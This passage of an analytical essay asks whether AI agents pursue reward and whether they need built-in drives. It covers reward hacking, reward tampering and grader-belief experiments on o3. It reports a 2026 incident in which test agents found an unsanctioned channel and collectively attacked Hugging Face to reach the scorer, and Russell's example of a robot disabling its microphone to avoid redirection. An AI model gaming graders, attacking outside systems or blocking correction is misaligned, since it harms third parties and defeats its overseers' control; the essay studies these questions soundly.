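Turner's argument depended on agents not thinking about reward early in training. In a later essay, Turner withdraws this premise for language models, because they learn from text that includes discussions of reinforcement learning before they are trained with rewards. From the start of reward training, a model can therefore consider which answers its automated grader will accept, and reward can strengthen this habit.

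As Turner had noted in the original essay, varied training could further strengthen a model's tendency to pursue what the grader rewards. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, working out what the grader rewards can earn credit in all of them, while an interest in writing good sonnets earns credit in only one.

Graders also make mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts a shortcut in 5% of tasks where its designers wanted a proper solution. On those tasks, a model that aims at the grader's approval can take the shortcut whenever the proper solution is too hard, and earn rewards that a more faithful model misses. On the other 95%, the two may behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training then cannot penalise the first model's motive, because both models get the same score.

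Turner answers arguments from selection by noting that evolution selected for reproduction without producing people who mainly aim to have as many descendants as possible. Selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches the one red object in a room, training favours wanting red objects as much as it favours wanting reward. This shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but the reply weakens when the grader makes mistakes, because the agent can then get reward without achieving the intended result, or achieve the result without getting reward.

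Whether an agent comes to pursue reward also depends on the learning algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner agrees about AIXI, a theoretical agent whose definition includes an explicit search for the actions with the most reward, but doubts that practical training produces anything like it. Only experiments can settle whether language models pursue reward.

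### From CoinRun to reward hacking

In an early experiment on what agents learn from reward, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

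The result shows that the agent had not learned to seek coins in general, although its designers rewarded it for collecting them. It also gives no evidence that the agent pursued reward, since running past the coin earned none. But it doesn't show whether the agent had a goal of reaching the right-hand end or only a routine of running right. The experimenters could have tested this by blocking the usual path and leaving a longer one that began by going left.

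Newer evidence comes from cheating by language models, which researchers call reward hacking. Turner complains that the term covers two things. One is specification gaming, in which a model meets the stated test in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of having it calculate them. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. He thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming.

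That seems right as a description of the behaviour, but it doesn't establish the motive. A model that writes in the answers may be pursuing the reward, may treat passing the tests as its task, or may be repeating a trick that worked in training. One could distinguish the last two explanations by giving the model a problem where the usual trick fails but a new one would work.

An agent's written reasoning offers some evidence of whether it pursues reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a second model to record whether the reasoning merely mentions a grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or expresses suspicion of a test. But even an explicit reason is ambiguous. Turner says that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

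Turner cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, as support. Researchers gradually encouraged the model Claude to modify its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong, general goal of tampering with reward. It is weaker evidence against the goal of getting a high score, because a model could have that goal and still not consider tampering, or have learned to avoid it.

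Other researchers have studied what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers could partly prevent this with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask for the cheat, so that cheating no longer disobeys them. Rewarding the same action can therefore have different effects, depending on how the model interprets the action. This supports Turner's claim that a reward doesn't determine by itself what goal a model learns. But these studies don't show whether a model that misbehaves more widely has become keener on reward or more willing to break rules in general.

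### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best test so far changes a model's beliefs about the grader while keeping the task the same. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the instructions because models often recognise such statements as a test.

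They applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved earlier and later in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is the most informative figure. Before reading any documents, the later version broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the first column. A fixed desire to finish tasks, or a habit of finishing them, could explain that behaviour, but either would have led it to break the promise whatever the grader preferred. Instead, it nearly always kept its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

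The same pattern appeared with harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader during training, on average across 14 coding evaluations, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to reward hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

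These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval in itself or uses it to get something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A third possibility is that the model treats the grader as the authority on what its task is. A student who learns that the examiner wants short answers may write them because she takes that to be the assignment. The tests don't rule this out, because none of them offered a higher score for not doing what the grader asked for.

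The findings also concern unfinished versions of o3, not the version OpenAI released. The researchers expect reward-seeking to vary with the situation, so a model that thinks about graders in coding tasks might not do so in ordinary conversation.

### Agents that went looking for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test found an unsanctioned way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

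The investigators used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them seemed to be motivated mainly by getting information about the scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They could have passed by submitting those answers.

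A fixed routine can hardly explain this, since the agents gave up an available answer because of what they believed about the scorer. They also weren't seeking success as the test's designers intended it, since many recognised that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have wanted to pass the test, which is close to wanting reward. But test results aren't necessarily used in training, so a pass may not have been a reward signal. An agent could also believe that completing the task means passing the test.

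Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which further complicates the question of whether agents pursue reward itself. An agent that wanted only its own score would do this if its chances of success were already close to zero, and several reasoned that theirs were. Others wrote that they wanted to help their peers even though they would not benefit. Yet one agent abandoned a risky experiment because the risk to its own result outweighed what it might gain.

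Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine, among other things, whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

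### An experiment that could separate the motives

A decisive experiment would make reward, task success and the trained routine point to different actions. Suppose researchers have trained a model to repair faulty programs and reward it when a repair passes. They could then change the situation in three ways:

| Change | If it wants reward | If it wants working programs | If it follows a routine |
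|---|---|---|---|
| It can raise its score without repairing anything | Raises the score | Repairs the program | Makes its usual repair |
| Only an unfamiliar kind of repair works, and nobody scores it | Has no reason to try | Finds the new repair | Makes its usual repair |
| The program already works, but further edits still earn points | Keeps editing | Leaves it alone | Edits if the situation looks familiar |

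The researchers would have to give the model its beliefs about the score through training documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, because a model that suspected it was being tested might choose whatever it thought the researchers wanted to see. They would also need to vary what the score leads to. A model that seeks reward to avoid retraining should stop pursuing the score once it believes the score has no further consequences, while one that values the score in itself should continue.

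Turner has said his prediction would be proved wrong if a model chose to get reward without completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The model would have to do this after ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward. He would also want to see the result in a model that had not been trained on text about AI. Otherwise, the model might be imitating stories about machines that crave reward, rather than having acquired the desire from the reward signal alone.

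## Whether an artificial agent needs a base drive

Turner and Byrnes both discuss agents that engineers train with some kind of reward. An artificial agent might need a built-in drive, like hunger in an animal, or it might need only a good model of the world and a request from someone else.

### A map with no destination

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks intelligence and motivation are separate. In an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He compares this model to an architect's model of a house, which lets people work out how far the garage will be from the swimming pool before anyone builds either.

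In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can guide an ambulance to a hospital or a burglar to a bank. In his view, the neocortex learns where things are and how they behave, while older parts of the brain supply the motives. A machine that worked on the same principles as the neocortex would therefore have no goals unless its designers deliberately added them.

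Hawkins illustrates the division with a hungry animal. Its neocortex identifies two places where the animal has found food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them. Older brain areas associate tigers with danger, and they release chemicals that make the animal reject the second option.

He finds this reassuring about AI. He tells Fridman that intelligent machines will sometimes refuse commands, but only because engineers programmed them to, just as his car brakes when he steers towards an obstacle. He doesn't expect them to develop their own goals and disregard ours. He is much more afraid of machines that can copy themselves.

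The argument is convincing about maps, and Tolman's rats show that an animal can learn a maze before there is any food in it. But a planner also needs a way to decide which routes to consider and when to stop looking, and a map doesn't provide one.

### Something has to judge the plans

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that goals are separate from the world model. He objects that Hawkins makes adding them sound easy.

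Hawkins hopes that robots will one day build a habitat on Mars before people arrive. In another interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he imagines one trying to repair a tool without a screwdriver. It looks for something with similar features and tries a nail clipper. A world model lets the robot find this substitute, but something must also make it prefer a repaired tool to a broken one.

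In Byrnes's sketch of such a robot, the world model proposes plans and a separate judge approves or rejects them. If the judge understood Mars and machinery as well as the world model does, it would need motives of its own, and the same problem would arise for the judge. Byrnes therefore supposes that the judge is a fairly simple program. But a simple program can't recognise most of what the robot will have to think about. For example, the habitat might need an oxygen machine, the machine a gear, and the gear a lubricant that isn't available, and the programmers may never have thought about lubricants.

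In Byrnes's solution, value spreads backwards through the robot's plans. Suppose the judge gives the habitat a rating of 10. When the robot imagines how an oxygen machine would make the habitat possible, the judge stores a slightly lower rating for the pattern of activity that represents the machine, without interpreting the pattern. If each step keeps 90% of the value, the oxygen machine gets 9, the gear 8.1 and the lubricant about 7.3. The robot now has a reason to look for lubricant. This resembles temporal difference learning, except that the robot only has to imagine the steps.

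The stored ratings explain how an agent could pursue subgoals that nobody foresaw, but not where the original rating of 10 comes from, because the judge can't recognise a habitat either. Byrnes considers this an unsolved problem and sees two ways an agent could go wrong. The programmers might give the judge a crude substitute for what they want, such as a company's share price, which a capable machine could raise by hacking the stock exchange. Or the stored ratings might drift away from how the judge would rate the real outcome. Byrnes points out that Hawkins welcomes something like this drift in people, since his book explains how the neocortex can thwart the older brain.

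Some unforeseen subgoals would be unwelcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If its owner is about to ask for tea instead, the robot can predict that hearing the request would stop it from fetching coffee, so it gives a high rating to a plan to switch off its microphone. This example is a good answer to Hawkins's claim that a machine would ignore later requests only if someone designed it to. Hawkins could reply that engineers should give the robot a better goal, such as doing whatever its owner currently wants. Byrnes would agree, but he thinks nobody knows how to reliably give a robot such a goal.

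The judge could be more complex, such as a neural network that engineers train to recognise good plans, and it could do so without motives of its own. Byrnes accepts this possibility, but someone would still have to provide examples of good and bad plans, and those examples would contain the evaluation.

Another option is to build a system that only predicts, without a judge. Byrnes used to find this attractive, but he now doubts such a system would be very capable. To solve a hard problem, a thinker has to break it into parts, try ideas and abandon the ones that don't work. Byrnes thinks people learn to do this because some ways of thinking lead to reward. Accurate prediction can't replace reward here. If a system predicts that it will think about lubricants next and then does so, the prediction is correct whether or not the thought was useful.

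Hawkins and Byrnes both think a machine gets its motives from something other than its world model. They disagree about how hard it is to supply those motives, and so far Hawkins has said much less than Byrnes about how to do it.

### Goal states in the Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins's work led to the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit organisation that builds AI based on his theory of the neocortex. According to the theory, the human neocortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns, and each learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how its sensor moves. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) point out in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* that every column seems to send output to brain areas that control movement. The project's software, Monty, has "learning modules" in place of columns.

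These modules have goals of a sort, in that a learning module can issue a goal state, which describes a situation for the rest of the system to bring about, such as a sensor in a particular position. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a paper that describes Monty, explains how a goal state is generated, using the example of an object that might be a mug or a can of soup. The module compares its models of the two and finds that they differ most at the mug's handle. It then issues a goal state for the sensor to move there.

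Suppose the module considers the mug and the can equally likely. Checking for a handle would settle which one it is and remove ln 2 = 0.69 of uncertainty, the same amount as the trip to the bakery that is open half the time. Touching the smooth side would remove none, because both models predict the same sensation there. A module that always checks the more informative place follows a standard that it didn't learn from any other evaluation. By the definition used so far, that standard is a base drive, although a very limited one. It also fits Hawkins's argument, since the designers put it there.

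For larger tasks, modules can pass goal states to one another. A reply from the project in the forum discussion *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion* describes how a system could make coffee this way. Different modules would hold knowledge about planning a day, the layout of the kitchen, coffee machines and power buttons, and each would contribute when the task required it. The project expects every module to be able to generate goal states, so no single part would do all the planning. The reply suggests that layer 5 of the cortex may generate goal states in the brain, but calls the idea speculative.

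In the coffee example from *The Thousand Brains Project*, the power button matters because of the coffee, but this chain of goals doesn't explain why the system should want coffee. The paper puts an innate requirement at the top of the chain. It also leaves to future work the goals that involve changing the world rather than moving a sensor to learn about it. The project therefore has a promising account of how one goal leads to another, but it hasn't yet built the part that would start the process.

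Reward has only a minor place in the Thousand Brains Project's plans. The project's *FAQ* argues that mammals learn their models of the world without reward signals. A child learning to ride a bicycle has already seen other people pedal, so she doesn't have to move at random until something works. She can also use her knowledge of causes to work out which actions led to a success. If she flips a switch, a door opens and she climbs onto a platform, she knows that the tune she was humming had nothing to do with it. The project might later add reinforcement learning for skills that need fine adjustment, a role it compares to processing below the cortex.

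That is a sensible use of reinforcement learning, but it gives reward a role only in carrying out goals, not in choosing them. Hawkins and colleagues also leave the connections from the cortex to the striatum out of their review of the cortex's long-range connections. That is reasonable for a paper about the cortex and thalamus, but Byrnes places most of the thought assessors in and around the striatum, so on his account a plan gets its value through these connections.

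### Where other designs put the evaluation

Few AI researchers have tried to copy the neocortex so closely, but all of them have had to put evaluation somewhere. The main designs differ in how much the designers fix in advance:

| Design | What the designers fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward function | How much each outcome is worth | How to get it |
| Goal as an input | That reaching the goal is good | Which goal the user supplies |
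| Invented goals | How to choose among possible goals | Which goals the agent comes up with |
| Simulated body | Needs and their set points | Which need is most urgent now |
| Evolved reward function | What it takes to survive or be selected | Which rewards evolve |
| Language model | Text to predict, then rules for grading answers | What the user asks for |

DQN, the system that learned to play Atari games, had a fixed reward function based on the score. If its engineers had wanted it to lose as slowly as possible, they would have had to change the reward and retrain it.

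An agent that receives its goal as an input is more flexible. Suppose one moves around a grid of nine squares, a step at a time. Its reward is 1 when it enters the square that matches its goal, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a goal in the top right-hand corner, the values of the other squares are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 1 | Goal |
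| Centre | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

From the square in the middle of the grid, the agent should go up or right, because both moves lead to a square worth 1, while going left or down leads to a square worth 0.81. If the user changes the goal to the top left-hand corner, the values are mirrored and the agent should go up or left. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) describes networks trained with both the state and the goal as inputs, so that what they learn about some goals can help with new ones.

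These agents may rarely reach a distant goal by accident, and without a success they have no reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) offers a solution. If the agent sets out for the top right-hand corner and ends up in the top left, it learns from the attempt as though the top left had been its goal. In one test, an agent had to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by changing one digit at a time. The standard method failed with rows of more than 13 digits, but with hindsight it could handle 50.

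Goal-conditioned agents resemble O'Reilly's picture of a person who has committed to a goal, because the goal determines what counts as reward. But they pursue whatever goal they are given, so an agent told to reach the top right-hand corner can't work out that the corner isn't worth visiting.

Other agents set some of their own goals. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair et al., 2018) describes a robot that generates images of possible scenes and practises making its camera view match them. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals* (Colas et al., 2020) describes a simulated agent that makes new goals by recombining descriptions it has learned. For example, an agent that knows what it means to grasp a plant and to feed an animal could try to feed the plant. People's playful goals also tend to reuse familiar parts.

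An agent that can invent many goals needs a way to choose among them. One common method is to prefer goals on which the agent is improving. Suppose its success rate has risen from 90% to 92% on one goal and from 20% to 50% on another, and has stayed at 0% on a third. It would practise the second, because the first is nearly mastered and the third may be impossible. Molinaro and Collins found that people have similar preferences. In the agent, though, engineers wrote the preference for improvement, so it chooses among its own goals by a standard it was given.

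Agents with simulated bodies and rewards like those in Keramati and Gutkin's theory switch from meeting one need to meeting another without being told to. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in The Transmitter, suggests that this sort of balancing is what makes animals so hard to imitate. A mouse that raids a pantry every day has to pursue food over a long time while also serving several competing objectives. The essay argues that engineers can't expect robust goals to emerge from simply combining modules for perception, planning and action. But artificial needs can interfere with an agent's task, as when a household robot that needs to keep its battery charged stops cooking dinner to recharge.

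Designers can also leave the rewards to evolution. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, a 1991 paper by David Ackley and Michael Littman, describes a simulation in which artificial creatures looked for food and avoided predators. Each creature inherited one network that evaluated situations and another that chose actions. The evaluation network stayed the same throughout the creature's life and trained the action network. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longer than those that could do only one. Ackley and Littman did not specify which situations the creatures should find good, but creatures whose evaluations led them to starve left few descendants.

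Evolved rewards can differ from what evolution selects for. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched for the best reward function for an agent that could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They measured the agent's success purely by how much of the time it wasn't hungry. The best reward functions still gave less reward for being thirsty than for not being thirsty, because an agent that learned to drink could then eat. Avoiding thirst was therefore good in itself for the agent, although the designers valued it only as a means to avoiding hunger. This supports Byrnes's view that animals can have many innate drives besides survival and reproduction. It also shows that a drive doesn't have to come from an earlier drive, since a selection process that has no drives can produce one.

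### Do language models have goals?

A language model learns in two main stages. In the first, engineers train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the error falls from 1.39 to 0.69. The error measures how well the model predicts the text. It doesn't make any event in the world good or bad, and the model's predictions don't change the text.

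In the later stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that people or automated graders approve of. Neither stage is normally running when someone uses the finished model, but the training still affects how the model responds to the user's request.

Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, argued on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in September 2025 that predicting text does not give a system a real goal. He sees intelligence as largely about achieving goals, and he thinks a goal has to involve changing the world. A language model that predicts what a person would say has no standard for deciding whether that was the right thing to say. Reinforcement learning provides such a standard, because the right action is the one that leads to more reward.

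Sutton seems right about the first stage of training. Butlin reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, denying that a model trained only on prediction is an agent. But Sutton's objection applies much less clearly after reinforcement learning. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, brought up models that solve mathematical problems, Sutton allowed that a system can be given the goal of finding a proof. He distinguished this from learning about the world through experience, which he thinks language models still can't do properly. That may be a serious limitation, but an agent could have goals even if it learned nothing further.

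Prediction may also contribute more to goals than Sutton allows. Working out what a chess player is trying to do helps to predict the next move in a record of the game. A model that has learned to do this for millions of writers can represent many goals, and a request can make one of them relevant. This would explain how a model can work toward a goal it has never been rewarded for reaching, though it wouldn't show that reaching any of these goals matters to the model.

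AI researchers also disagree about whether language models will need anything like a steering subsystem. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that any AI designed like a brain would need at least a simple one. Byrnes expects researchers to adopt such a design eventually, because he doesn't think language models will lead to true general intelligence. Many others think large enough language models can do without a steering subsystem. Marblestone concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

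### How steadily models pursue what people ask for

Several recent measurements bear on whether models pursue the goals in their instructions. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal. They gave models tasks such as building a tower from blocks of uncertain height, and tested the necessary skills separately to distinguish models that fail because they can't measure a block from those that can but don't.

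Suppose a model's skills should allow it to build a tower 80 centimetres high, while choosing at random would give 20. If it builds one of 65 centimetres, it has achieved (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75 of the possible improvement. Most of the models fell short of what their skills allowed, and prompts encouraging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. By this measure, a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from its overall performance. The measure is useful, but it tests only goals that the experimenters supplied.

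Another risk is that a model will gradually drift from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue something else. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words and parts of words) in the hardest test, but all the models drifted to some extent.

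The newest figures on long tasks come from METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, it had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

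These results weaken the doubts in The Transmitter, whose example is that nobody could yet trust a language model to submit a grant application through a government website. They don't refute its broader point, because METR's tasks have a clear end and were chosen by someone else. A time horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean a model wants the same thing for 16 hours. It could complete a long task by responding sensibly at each step to the original request and a record of its progress, which both stay in the text it reads.

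Whether a model acting on a request has a goal depends partly on the definition. The request represents the outcome and guides the model's actions, so the model has a goal by the definition used so far. That the representation is written down seems a poor reason to deny this, since a woman with a shopping list also has a goal. Stronger evidence is that a model finds new means when the usual ones fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this, although they seem to have been trying to pass the test rather than do what its designers wanted.

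### What an agent might need a drive for

An artificial agent doesn't need a base drive to learn how the world works. Monty builds models of objects without reward, and language models learn a great deal from prediction alone. Both need some measure of error, but that measure doesn't determine which outcomes are worth having. To learn which actions are better, an agent needs some source of evaluation. It can get this evaluation indirectly by imitation, as a network does when it learns to copy DQN's moves, but those moves were good only because DQN had learned from the game score.

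An agent does not seem to need a drive of its own to act on a request. A goal-conditioned agent goes to whichever square the user chooses, and a language model can work for a long time on a task that meets no need of its own. In both cases, training or design has made the agent treat the request as a goal.

However, requests leave a lot out. If the hungry woman asks a robot to get her some dinner, she expects it not to steal the food, spend a month's wages or push past other customers. The robot has to evaluate possibilities she didn't mention, which is the best argument for Byrnes's claim that something has to judge the plans. But the robot could learn to do this from human writing and graded examples. Its evaluations would then come from people who have drives, and the robot itself would not need anything like hunger.

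Setting goals without a request is harder. A program could do it without any evaluation by picking a square at random, going there and picking another, but it would have no reason to prefer one square to another or to give up on one it couldn't reach. All the agents above that choose goals sensibly rely on a standard supplied by designers or evolution, such as improvement, information or the state of a simulated body. A language model told to do whatever it likes might choose something sensible using preferences absorbed from text and training. That would show that an agent can choose goals without a drive designed for the purpose, but not that it can choose them without evaluation, because the text and the training both contain a great deal of it.

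The evidence is weakest on whether anything can matter to an agent without a base drive. Behaviour can't settle this, because theories of desire disagree about what to look for. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that a robot would need something at stake, and proposed building robots from soft materials that can be damaged and having them monitor and protect their own condition. Such a robot would have needs in a more literal sense than a program with a falling number labelled "energy". But people who think only feelings matter would still want evidence that the robot felt something before agreeing that a low battery was bad for it.
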